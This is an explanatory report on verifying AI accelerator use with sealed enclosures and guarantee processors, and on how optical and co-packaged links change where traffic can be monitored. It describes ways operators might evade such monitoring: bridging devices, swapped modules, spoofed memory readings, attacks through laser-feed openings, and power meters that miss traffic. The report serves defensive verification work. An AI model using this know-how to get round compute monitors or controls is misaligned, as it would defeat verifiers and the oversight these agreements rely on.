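# Optical links and co-packaged optics in tamper-evident AI hardware

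## Background: guarantee processors, sealed enclosures and optical links

Tamper-evident AI hardware is computing equipment whose housing shows traces if anyone opens or alters it. Interest in it comes from efforts to verify how companies and states use AI accelerators, the specialized chips (mostly Nvidia graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run large AI models. The usual plan is to put the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a small separate processor that monitors the accelerator's activity and signs statements about it. Outsiders can then check the signatures without seeing the work.

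An accelerator in such an enclosure still has to exchange data with thousands of others, usually over optical fiber when they are in different racks. The fibers pass through the enclosure wall into space that the operator controls. The reliability of the signed statements therefore depends partly on whether the small processor monitored the data before it left, and on whether the data went to its recorded destination. Chipmakers have also begun to convert the signal to light inside the chip's package (co-packaged optics) instead of in a removable module at the edge of the board, which changes where a monitoring component can be placed.

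### The flexHEG proposal

One worked-out design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned a three-part series on it. In the overview volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that major powers will not accept serious limits on their AI programs without credible assurance that their rivals accept them too. Inspections close enough to give that assurance would expose secrets, and it is extremely hard to find a third party that every major power would trust to carry them out. The hardware is meant to replace that third party.

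A guarantee processor should support claims about how AI hardware is used. An operator might want to prove that it trained a model with fewer than some number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run), that its chips are roughly where it says they are, or that a model runs only on approved devices. Many devices would pool their records to show outsiders that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the actual figure.

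Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, divide the system into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator, checks locally whether a given rule was followed, and issues a signed certificate if it was. The owner decides whether to show the certificate to anyone. In a stricter configuration, the processor also enforces the rule by blocking the accelerator from running.

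A separate processor is easier to audit than the accelerator itself. An accelerator is very complex and full of its maker's trade secrets, so a rival government is unlikely to be able to confirm that it contains no backdoor. A guarantee processor can be much simpler, and its designers can publish it in full, so auditors could scan randomly selected chips and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and accepting the majority result. The processor would need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and a fair amount of computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like roughly enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

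Its data could come from the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, and the accelerator's built-in performance counters, power draw and network traffic. Network traffic is especially useful for large jobs, because each accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication when seen alone, and only the movement of data between accelerators shows what the whole group is computing.

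### The enclosure, and where to draw it

Software can already use security features in existing processors to produce signed records of what a machine ran. Petrie and Aarne think this approach would be quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access, which is the reason for adding an enclosure.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces when someone opens it. These traces are enough to support claims about the past if inspectors check for them. Much of the technique already exists in nuclear monitoring, which uses seals and round-the-clock cameras. Researchers have reported ways to defeat some older seals, but defeating them unnoticed across a large share of a data center's accelerators would be much harder than doing it once.

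When someone breaches a tamper-responsive enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or destroys the accelerator. Sensors monitor, for instance, the electrical resistance of a fine conductive mesh in the wall, and a battery keeps them running when the external power is off. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy the chip: capacitors that discharge a damaging voltage into it, one-time switches that permanently alter its circuits, and (more experimentally) a reactive material that burns it. Commitments about the future need a response this drastic, because an operator could otherwise accept a rule today and cut out the guarantee processor next year.

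A physically unclonable function falls between these two. It derives the secret key from measured properties of the wall, so drilling through the wall changes the measurement and the key is lost. It needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks. Active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds.

In April 2025, four products with such enclosures, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification scheme for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think that a nation-state could likely defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model, but thousands to escape a limit on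 large training runs.

The wall could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray holding several accelerators, a whole rack, or even a data center. A chip-sized enclosure forces an attacker to use advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and manufacturers can add it early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert parts. It must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a chip like Nvidia's B200, so it has to either be very thin and conductive or let coolant through while keeping tools out.

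A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design because it can follow standard rack dimensions and requires less knowledge of the particular accelerator. But it gives an attacker more surface to work on, one breach exposes many accelerators, and repairs can require removing the seal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) derives a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's published account of training its Llama 3 model. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have one roughly every 29 days. Not every failure requires a technician to open the rack, but a seal that has to be removed several times a year gives weaker protection. Designers can instead include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. This works better when every accelerator connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's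 NVL72 rack, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed device disrupts the routing around it.

The choice of enclosure also determines which data crosses it. In an NVL72 rack, the 72 accelerators exchange data through switches in the same rack over NVLink, Nvidia's very fast short-range connection. This scale-up network is separate from the scale-out network, in which network cards send data to other racks over slower optical links. If the enclosure surrounds the whole rack, only the scale-out traffic crosses it, but if each chip has its own enclosure, both kinds do.

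### The interlock

A guarantee processor can sit beside the accelerator's data path or on it. Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a guarantee component on the path. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the interlock, or at least through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read.

An interlock is harder to defeat than a monitor that plugs into a spare slot on the board and reads the accelerator's memory on request. That monitor's readings pass through several other components, and someone who controls one of them can return the memory contents of an innocent job while a forbidden job runs. The forbidden job continues normally because it doesn't depend on what the monitor receives. An interlock monitors the same data that the accelerators work with, so an operator who feeds it a false stream also feeds that stream to the accelerators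 at the other end, and the computation fails.

An interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to fit to a new chip whose maker shares little information. But it monitors only the data that passes through it, and a record of that traffic does not by itself establish what the accelerator did with the data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine the interlock with memory readings and recompute a sample of the results. They leave open how hard it would be to falsify the overall picture if the network record were accurate but the memory readings were not. The arrangement also fails if data can bypass the interlock, so the enclosure has to surround both the interlock and the accelerator.

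The drawback of an interlock is that it must keep up with every increase in data rate, whereas a sensor beside the path can run slowly and stay in service for years. The speed required depends heavily on where the interlock sits. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads towards the wider network. They favor the slowest of these locations and would rebuild the network card as the interlock. Network cards already encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and data center owners can replace them without redesigning the accelerator. Because NVLink traffic does not pass through the network card, this choice works best with an enclosure large enough to keep NVLink inside.

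### What anyone has built

FlexHEG remains a design proposal. The third part of the series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), calls it "a proposed technology". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. The technical volume aims for deployment by 2027 and outlines a development effort of $10 million to $100 million. It says deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts prove easy to fit to existing hardware. It estimates that accelerators with built-in guarantees would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them.

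Most of the existing hardware measures power. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution power readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200 NVL with current sensors from Amodo Design. Power readings can help identify the type of workload and are hard to fake without physical changes, but they do not capture the data on a network link. In a LessWrong hiring post by jonathan h, TamperSec describes itself as a developer of secure enclosures for AI hardware.

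Network monitoring has reached the simulation stage. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of a data center, outside any chip-level enclosure, that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic in and out. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They note that other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, so the simulation's speed may be a poor guide to the speed of real hardware. They also say the design still needs empirical validation, and call for a hardware demonstration. By late 2026, no public report had been found of a prototype guarantee processor that handles live accelerator traffic, though unpublished work may exist.

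### Who would interfere with a fiber

Petrie and Aarne distinguish external attackers from operators. They divide operators into covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, and overt adversaries, who break the rules openly. In verification terms, the operator is the Prover, who makes claims about the hardware, and the Verifier checks those claims.

The external attacker, perhaps a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee, wants to steal a copy of the data passing through a fiber. The main target is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself. Access to one well-placed point may be enough. The Prover and the Verifier share an interest in stopping this attacker, since neither wants the weights to leak.

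A covert operator usually owns the data on its fibers already and gains little by copying it. Instead, it wants the fiber to carry traffic that the records omit, for example by connecting declared accelerators to undeclared machines or by joining two clusters that it reported as separate. Petrie and Aarne list such bridging devices among the attacks to expect. The operator also wants a copy in one case, when a developer lets another state run its model on sealed devices but keeps the weights secret. The host of the hardware then has the same motive as a thief, and unlimited access to the cables.

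Fear of discovery limits what a covert operator can do. A company has to rely on a few trusted employees, although the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens of people, and it can tamper with only the few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. A state could assign hundreds of specialists, and if it helps design the guarantee hardware, it could plant a subtle weakness years in advance.

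An overt operator, such as a government that renounces a treaty, does not care about leaving traces. It wants its accelerators to work without the rules, and it wants a method it can repeat on thousands or millions of them. Secretly rerouting a fiber has no value to it. But the fiber passes through the enclosure wall, so it may offer a way to attack the guarantee processor without setting off the sensors, or to keep supplying data to an accelerator whose guarantee processor no longer works. Defending against this operator requires a response that disables the chip in time, because tamper evidence alone would not stop it. Petrie and Aarne exclude this adversary for agreements that need only verification, because a state that openly breaks the rules has already revealed that it is not complying.

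### How an optical link works

In an optical link, a laser emits steady infrared light, and a modulator varies the light's brightness in step with the electrical data signal. Some short links have no modulator and instead vary the current through the laser. The light then enters the fiber, a thin strand of glass whose core bends light more strongly than the glass around it, so light striking the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core. At the far end, a photodiode converts the light into an electrical current proportional to its brightness. Circuits then amplify the current and identify each transmitted symbol, tens of billions of times per second. Traffic in the opposite direction normally uses a separate fiber.

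Each such chain of modulator, light path and photodiode is called a lane. Faster links run several lanes in parallel, either on separate fibers or as separate colors of light on the same fiber. For example, an 800-gigabit-per-second link may have eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second each. The sender splits the data into small pieces and distributes them across the lanes, so someone who copies one lane of eight gets fragments that make up an eighth of the stream.

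The simplest optical signaling uses two light levels, bright and dim, so each symbol carries one bit. Most fast data-center links now use four levels, a scheme called PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation). Each symbol then carries two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11), so a lane sending about 53 billion symbols per second transmits about 106 gigabits per second, of which 100 are data and the rest overhead. However, fitting four levels into the same range shrinks the gap between neighboring levels to a third, so much less noise is enough to turn one symbol into another.

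PAM4 links therefore make errors all the time, and the receiver corrects them using redundant symbols that the sender adds. In the code that Ethernet commonly uses at these speeds, each block holds 514 ten-bit symbols of data and 30 check symbols, and the receiver can correct up to 15 wrong symbols per block. A link can get roughly one bit in 4,000 wrong before correction and still deliver almost error-free data. Above that error rate it fails quickly, so users may notice nothing while the light weakens and then lose the connection altogether. Error correction does not keep the data secret, because the code is public and an eavesdropper who collects enough light can apply it just as the intended receiver does.

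Engineers express the loss of light in decibels (dB). If P_in is the power that enters a component and P_out the power that leaves it, then

loss in dB = 10 × log₁₀(P_in / P_out).

A component that loses 1 percent of the light has a loss of 0.04 dB. Losing half is 3 dB, and losing nine tenths is 10 dB. Decibels are convenient because losses along a path add up. Two splitters that each pass on half the light lose 3 dB each, or 6 dB together, which leaves a quarter of the light. The related unit dBm gives absolute power relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −10 dBm is a tenth of that. The penalty for PAM4's smaller gaps is about 4.8 dB, a factor of three in light.

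Every optical link has a budget, the total loss it tolerates before the receiver fails. If a link has a budget of 4 dB and its connectors and fiber already use 2 dB, the remaining 2 dB would let someone divert up to 37 percent of the light before the link stopped working. Diverting 1 percent would use only 0.04 dB of that margin, but the diverted beam would be 20 dB weaker than the light in the fiber, so reading it would require an amplifier or a far more sensitive receiver than the one at the end of the link.

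## Where electrical signals become light, and on which side of the wall

A guarantee processor is an electronic device, so it can read data most easily while the data is still an electrical signal. Most links today have ample space for this, because the signal crosses 15 to 30 centimeters of circuit board before a removable module converts it to light. In a co-packaged design, the conversion happens inside the chip's package, within millimeters of the chip, and the fiber starts there.

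### The path through a pluggable module

A bit that a GPU sends to a GPU in another rack first crosses a circuit board to a network card, which places it in an addressed packet and splits the packet across several lanes. Each lane's electrical signal travels along a copper trace to a pluggable transceiver, which sits in a metal cage at the edge of the board. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an industry analysis from the firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the transceiver turns this signal into light. The signal has weakened and blurred on the way, so a digital signal processor (DSP) restores its shape and timing and recovers the symbols. A driver circuit then strengthens the signal, a modulator imprints it on laser light, and the light enters the fiber.

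At the switch, a similar module turns the light back into an electrical signal. The switch chip reads the address, and another module sends the bit on. In a two-level network the bit can pass through three switches and become light four times before it arrives.

On its way out of the server, the bit passes four places where a separate electronic component could read it:

- Between the GPU and the network card. The rebuilt network card that Petrie and Aarne propose would read the data here. If the card does the encrypting, the data arrives here unencrypted.
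- On the copper trace between the network card's chip and the cage. A component here would receive each lane and send a fresh copy onwards. Manufacturers already sell chips that do this to refresh weak signals (retimers), though an ordinary retimer does not interpret packets.
- At the module socket. The sockets follow industry standards, and customers can generally choose a transceiver maker independently of the switch maker, so a Verifier could specify a module with a monitoring chip in it. An operator could just as easily swap that module for another.
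- Inside the module, after the DSP has recovered the symbols.

Every port of a conventional switch offers the same trace, socket and DSP.

Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss between a switch chip and a pluggable module at up to 22 dB for a 200-gigabit-per-second lane. This loss occurs in copper and is separate from the optical link budget. At 22 dB, only about 0.6 percent of the signal's power reaches the module. A component that tapped a little of the signal near the cage would receive almost no power, and it would further degrade a signal that is already difficult for the DSP to recover. A practical reader on the trace would probably have to receive and resend the whole signal, which would make it an interlock.

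### The path through a co-packaged switch

Nvidia sells two families of co-packaged switches, Quantum-X Photonics for InfiniBand (a network standard common in AI clusters) and Spectrum-X Photonics for Ethernet. Neither uses the long trace, the cage or the pluggable module. The bit leaves the switch chip, crosses a short stretch of wiring in the package and enters an optical engine, an electronic chip and a photonic chip stacked within microns of each other. There it controls a ring modulator, a tiny loop beside the light's path. A small voltage changes how much light the loop draws out of that path, and so how much continues to the fiber.

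Nvidia gives the electrical loss on this route as about 4 dB, so some 40 percent of the signal's power survives. The 18 dB improvement means 63 times as much power gets through. A signal this strong needs no DSP, so Nvidia leaves it out and reports that power use falls from about 30 watts per interface to as little as 9. These are the manufacturer's own figures. Lambda, a cloud company that installed early samples, reports in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* that the loss falls from roughly 20 dB to 4 dB.

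In a co-packaged link, a monitor loses both the trace and the separate DSP, which in a pluggable link sits outside the switch chip and already recovers clean digital symbols. The remaining electrical connections are all inside the package. The switch maker could build a monitoring circuit into the switch chip or the optical engine, but an operator or inspector could not add one later the way they might swap a pluggable module.

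Quantum-X is a partial exception. Nvidia says in a technical post about its manufacturing partners that it mounts three optical engines on a removable subassembly, which plugs into a socket on the switch package. A technician can therefore break the electrical connection between the switch chip and the engines. A monitor placed there would have to fit into a liquid-cooled assembly and relay 24 lanes in each direction at 200 gigabits per second, which would be hard to engineer. Spectrum-X has no such socket, because Nvidia solders its 32 engines directly to the package and makes only the optical connector detachable.

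Lambda says that everything in the optical path except the lasers is inside a "sealed package". Nvidia describes an airtight seal around the fiber interface that keeps out contaminants. Neither company claims that the seal would reveal an attempt to open the package, so it should not be treated as tamper-evident.

Co-packaging a switch changes only the switch's end of each link. The other end is usually a network card next to the accelerators, and that card still uses a pluggable module. On its product page, Nvidia shows a Quantum-X switch connecting GB300 racks, its current Blackwell Ultra systems, with pluggable modules. In *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects the network cards of the next platform, Vera Rubin, to use pluggables too, although of a "linear" type that has no DSP. A guarantee processor in the same enclosure as the accelerators therefore keeps its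 electrical reading points when the operator buys co-packaged switches. It loses the trace and the socket only if the network card or the accelerator itself becomes co-packaged. A Verifier who had planned to monitor traffic at the switches would need the switch maker's help or one of the workarounds in the next section.

### The external laser feed

Co-packaged engines usually contain no laser. Patel and colleagues note that the laser is often the first part to fail, and *Co-Packaged Optics at Scale*, an interview published by the semiconductor industry association SEMI, adds that many laser materials perform poorly at the temperatures next to a large chip. Nvidia therefore puts the lasers in separate modules that technicians can replace without disturbing the rest of the switch. Each module contains eight lasers, which send steady light through fibers to the optical engines, where the modulators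 add the data.

The published numbers for the Quantum-X Q3450-LD switch agree with one another. It has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second with four lanes each, or 576 lanes in each direction. Each laser module supplies 32 lanes, so the switch needs 18 modules, and Lambda counted 18 on the front panel. The modules contain 144 lasers in total, one for every four lanes. The Spectrum-X switches use the same module. The version with one switch chip (512 lanes) has 16 modules, and the version with four chips (2,048 lanes) has 64.

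The Q3450-LD has four switch chips, each with six subassemblies of three engines, for a total of 72 engines. Each engine has eight fibers for outgoing data, eight for incoming data and two for laser light. That makes 1,152 data fibers and 144 laser fibers, so one in nine fibers attached to the switch packages is not meant to carry data. An inspector could use this count as a simple check, since any extra fiber would need an explanation.

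Nvidia says the laser modules sit in their own temperature-controlled space, separate from the main chassis. On the Q3450-LD they plug into the front panel, so their light reaches the packages through fibers inside the switch box. The laser feed therefore crosses a security boundary drawn around the package, but need not cross one drawn around the whole box. Any such crossing is an opening that lets light in, and a later section considers how an attacker might use it.

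### Four kinds of hardware that use light

The word "photonic" appears in descriptions of several kinds of AI hardware, and they differ in what leaves the enclosure.

In photonic computing, light does part of the arithmetic inside the accelerator, usually the multiplications. Modulators convert the input numbers to light, and detectors convert the results back to electrical signals. Computing with light does not determine how the accelerator communicates with other machines. The German company Q.ANT, for example, builds its photonic processor as a card for a standard PCIe slot, the electrical connection between a server's processor and its add-in cards. Data crosses the edge of the card electrically, so a guarantee processor could read the traffic there as it would for an ordinary GPU. Other photonic accelerators could have optical ports, so a Verifier would have to check each design's external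 connections.

An accelerator with optical input/output is close to the reverse. It computes electronically, as a GPU does now, but an optical engine in its package sends the results out as light. This is the hardest case for a separate guarantee processor, because the data is never in electrical form outside the package. Lightmatter has worked on both photonic computing and optical connections between chips, so a supplier's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of hardware is in the enclosure.

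Ordinary pluggable transceivers convert between electrical signals and light at the edge of the board, at both ends of the link. Co-packaged switches move this conversion into the switch and leave the accelerator unchanged.

Some designs fall in between. In near-packaged optics, the optical engine sits on its own small carrier next to the chip's package, and the signal still crosses some copper to reach it. On-board optics places the engine on the main circuit board, which would leave a stretch of trace that a monitor could read, but Patel and colleagues consider this design the "worst of both worlds" commercially. They see more promise in co-packaged copper, where well-insulated copper cables plug directly into the chip's package and bypass the board. This could double the speed per lane on short links inside a rack. There would be no trace on the board to monitor, but the signal would remain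 electrical along the whole cable.

### Drawing the wall around a package, a tray or a rack

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a useful example because its layout is public. Nvidia lists 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs across 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. Each compute tray also has eight ConnectX-9 network cards and one BlueField-4, a network processor that handles tasks such as storage and isolation between customers. A "spine" of 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack carries the NVLink traffic between trays. The table shows what would cross an enclosure at each level. It also includes the optical variants that Nvidia and its analysts expect later, and a co-packaged switch for comparison.

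| Enclosure around | Fibers that cross it | Data that crosses on copper | Data that stays on copper inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU package, as built today | None | All of it: NVLink and the links to the CPU and network cards | Traffic between the GPU and the memory in its package |
| One GPU package with optical input/output (not yet on sale) | Data fibers in both directions and the laser feed | Any links that the maker leaves electrical | Traffic between the GPU and its memory |
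| One Vera Rubin compute tray | Links from eight ConnectX-9 cards and one BlueField-4 | NVLink, through the spine | Traffic from GPUs to CPUs and network cards |
| One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Links from 144 ConnectX-9 cards and 18 BlueField-4 processors | No GPU-to-GPU traffic | All NVLink traffic |
| One rack of a planned eight-rack NVL576 system | The rack's network links, its NVLink connections to the other racks, and the laser feed if the lasers are outside | No GPU-to-GPU traffic | NVLink traffic within the rack |
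| One Quantum-X Q3450-LD switch | 1,152 data fibers, plus 144 laser feeds if the laser modules are outside | Management traffic | Traffic between the switch chips and the optical engines |

A current GPU package has no fibers, so optical links pose no problem at its wall. The difficulty there is the speed of NVLink. According to Patel and colleagues, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction on a Blackwell GPU, nine times as much as the GPU's share of the scale-out network.

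If GPU packages gain optical engines, the fibers will run directly from the package through the wall of even the smallest enclosure. The guarantee circuit would have to be inside the package, where only the chipmaker or its packaging contractor could put it, so a Verifier could no longer buy it from several independent manufacturers. The laser feed would also cross the wall. Counterpoint Research thinks the first designs will almost certainly use remote lasers for reliability, although SEMI describes pressure to move lasers closer to the chip or onto it. Putting the lasers inside the package would remove the feed, but a failed laser could require replacing the whole package.

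A tray-sized enclosure contains the network cards and the board that connects them to the GPUs, so a guarantee processor could read the scale-out traffic before it becomes light. But most of the GPUs' data leaves the tray through the copper spine, which is in the operator's space. Monitoring only the tray's fibers would miss most of the communication between GPUs, including anything sent between trays in the same rack.

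The rack is a more natural boundary for today's hardware, because all 260 terabytes per second of NVLink traffic stays inside it on copper. Patel and colleagues put copper's reach at this speed at two meters at most. That limit has kept NVLink within the rack and is why Nvidia has packed so many GPUs into one.

Designers also have to decide on which side of the wall to put the pluggable modules, which sometimes fail. If the modules are inside, only fiber crosses the wall, but a technician has to open the enclosure to replace one. If they are outside, replacement is easy, but the wall then has electrical sockets that an attacker can reach, and the operator controls the modules. Patel and colleagues report data that Meta presented in 2025, in which pluggable ports of 400 gigabits per second failed once per 550,000 hours. A GB300 rack has the equivalent of 144 such ports on its scale-out network,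 so as a rough estimate, one would fail about every five months. The co-packaged ports in the same data failed once per 2.6 million hours, so for the same bandwidth, one would fail about every two years. Both kinds of failure are rare compared with GPU failures, which already complicate sealing a whole rack.

The laser modules can also go inside or outside the switch enclosure. If they are inside, the enclosure has to contain spares or be opened for replacements, whereas light from outside modules has to enter through the wall on 144 fibers.

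### Hardware in use by late 2026

The largest known installation of co-packaged optics for AI is at Lambda's campus in Quebec. On 16 November 2026, Lambda announced that Quantum-X switches there connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Its press release, published in Photonics Online as *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, confirms that each switch has 144 ports and 18 removable light sources. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that the cluster runs production AI workloads. The performance figures and the claim that this is the first large-scale deployment come from Lambda and Nvidia.

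Lambda's planning table gives 216 switches for a cluster of 10,368 GPUs. If the Quebec network follows that plan, it has nearly 3,900 laser modules and about 249,000 data fibers attached to its switches. Any scheme that relies on inspecting fibers would have to handle that many, even though this cluster is small by the standards of the leading AI companies.

The same project shows that an announcement can come months before operation. GoPhotonics' *Lambda Named Launch Partner for NVIDIA Vera and STX* reported that the 10,000-GPU deployment was announced at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. On 1 June, Converge Digest's *Lambda Evaluates NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics CPO Switch* (2026) covered Lambda's account of unpacking and installing engineering samples.

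Spectrum-X Photonics is at an earlier stage. Nvidia planned to release it in the second half of 2026 and now says it is in full production. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*, TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages and tests them, Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC Communication builds the laser modules, and Foxconn assembles the switch. A Verifier who wanted assurance about the whole optical path would have to consider all five companies. StorageReview also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and Oracle among the early adopters integrating the switches, but it does not describe a running cluster comparable to Lambda's.

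Broadcom's co-packaged switch, Bailly, has the most detailed public test record. Meta ran 15 of these switches in a laboratory for 15 million port-hours, or about 11 months by Patel and colleagues' calculation. In the first 4 million port-hours, no link produced an error that the receiver could not correct. Patel and colleagues also cite an "unserviceable failure rate" of 0.06 percent and note that each such failure would take down 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second. They consider the results encouraging but want much larger trials outside the laboratory.

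Pluggable modules remain the default. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues expected only limited adoption of the first co-packaged switches, because the switches would save at most 7 percent of a cluster's cost and 4 percent of its power. Buyers also worried about repairs and about no longer being able to make transceiver suppliers compete for their business. Nvidia itself still invests in pluggables. Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor* describes a planned module for both switches and network cards that accepts electrical signals at 400 gigabits per second per lane. If the module succeeds, the trace and socket beside the accelerator could remain in use for another generation or more, but a component that reads the signals there would have to run twice as fast.

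### Optical links on the roadmap

Optical scale-up links would matter more for guarantee processors, because they would carry NVLink traffic through the rack wall. Nvidia plans to offer them with Rubin Ultra, the successor to the Rubin GPU, in a system called NVL576 that joins eight racks of 72 GPUs each. It has built a working internal prototype, Polyphe, from older GB200 hardware. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect copper to remain inside each rack and co-packaged optics to appear only on the NVLink switches that connect the racks. They also expect NVL576 to ship in low volume for testing.

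Accounts conflict about the following generation, Feynman, which is planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as promising both a copper version and a co-packaged version for scale-up. Counterpoint Research expects optical engines on the GPU package. Patel and colleagues report that Huang told financial analysts the largest Feynman system would be "all CPO", but they think the link from GPU to switch will be copper because of cost, reliability and manufacturing. They add that the plan could easily change.

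If Patel and colleagues are right, a guarantee processor could still read NVLink electrically between the GPU and the switch, provided that it could keep up with the traffic and the enclosure covered the whole rack. If Counterpoint Research is right, there would be no electrical signal to read there, and any monitor would have to be part of the GPU package or work with the optical signal.

Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* reported in October 2026 on Nvidia prototypes that bring the optical engines closer to the computing chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer*, the engines move from the package's organic base to the silicon layer that connects its chips, where the wiring is shorter and finer. Nvidia also demonstrated eight colors of light on one fiber, each carrying up to 32 gigabits per second, but this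 is still at the research stage. Someone monitoring such a fiber would have to separate the colors before reading any of them.

An industry standard could make independent monitoring somewhat easier. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* reports that Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have joined an agreement called the Optical Compute Interconnect. According to Counterpoint Research, the agreement covers the electrical interfaces, the packaging and the use of four or eight colors per fiber, but Nvidia will keep its own NVLink protocol on top. An independent company might therefore be able to build a component that receives the signal correctly but still need Nvidia's cooperation to interpret it.

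Other suppliers are working towards optical connections on accelerators. Ayar Labs designs small optical chips that other companies can build into their packages, and Lightmatter designs a photonic layer that goes underneath the computing chips. Patel and colleagues count both, along with Celestial AI, among the specialists that have moved beyond demonstrations and are choosing designs for volume manufacturing. Celestial AI has estimated that its sales could reach a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2028, and Patel and colleagues believe that most of this would come from scale-up links for Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerator. Such forecasts are evidence of customer interest, not of installed hardware. Marvell's *Co-Packaged Optics for Next Wave AI Data Centers* likewise describes work with equipment and cable makers to have the infrastructure ready when customers want to adopt co-packaged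 optics.

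## Seeing and metering traffic from inside the enclosure

A guarantee processor could determine four things about an optical link: whether it carries any light, how much data it carries, which machine is at the far end, and what the data contains. A photodiode can detect the light. To measure the volume of data, a circuit has to recover the symbols and separate real packets from filler. To identify the far machine, the processor needs a cryptographic exchange in which that machine proves it holds a particular key (described in the next section), because a sender can write any address in a packet. To read the data, the processor needs either access to it before encryption or the keys to decrypt it.

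| Measurement | Is the link lit? | How much data? | Who is at the far end? | What does the data contain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical power | Yes | Only an upper limit, from the link's rated speed | No | No |
| Packet and byte counters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Packet headers | Yes | Yes | Only the claimed address | No |
| Whole packets, unencrypted | Yes | Yes | Only the claimed address | Yes |
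| Key exchange with the far machine | Yes, during the exchange | No | Yes | No |

### Why brightness does not track traffic

An optical power meter would be the easiest sensor to add to a co-packaged link. A splitter just inside the enclosure wall could divert 1 percent of the light to a slow photodiode, weakening the signal by 0.04 dB, without help from the switch maker. If the light grew brighter as traffic rose, the meter would be a cheap way to measure traffic.

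Unfortunately, a busy link and an idle link are almost equally bright. An Ethernet transmitter with no packets to send fills the gap with idle characters, which keep the receiver synchronized. It also scrambles the whole stream, idle characters included, using a public rule in the Ethernet standard (IEEE 802.3). If dₙ is the nth bit of the original stream and sₙ is the scrambled bit that replaces it, then

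sₙ = dₙ ⊕ sₙ₋₃₉ ⊕ sₙ₋₅₈,

where the result is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output resembles a series of coin flips even when the input is the same idle character over and over. These frequent changes help the receiver keep time. Scrambling does not protect the data, since anyone can apply the rule in reverse. InfiniBand links at these speeds also fill the gaps and scramble the result.

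On a PAM4 lane, each of the four light levels therefore appears about a quarter of the time, whether or not there is any traffic. If the levels are P₀ to P₃, the average power is

(P₀ + P₁ + P₂ + P₃) / 4,

which does not depend on the amount of data. The average still varies a little by chance. A lane sends about 53 million symbols per millisecond, so the chance variation over that time is at most about 0.01 percent, and it is the same on an idle lane as on a busy one. Ordinary drift in the laser's output is likely to be much larger.

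A link with a power-saving mode is an exception. If it switches lanes off during quiet periods, a meter would at least record when they were on, but the operator could hide the pattern by keeping them on all the time.

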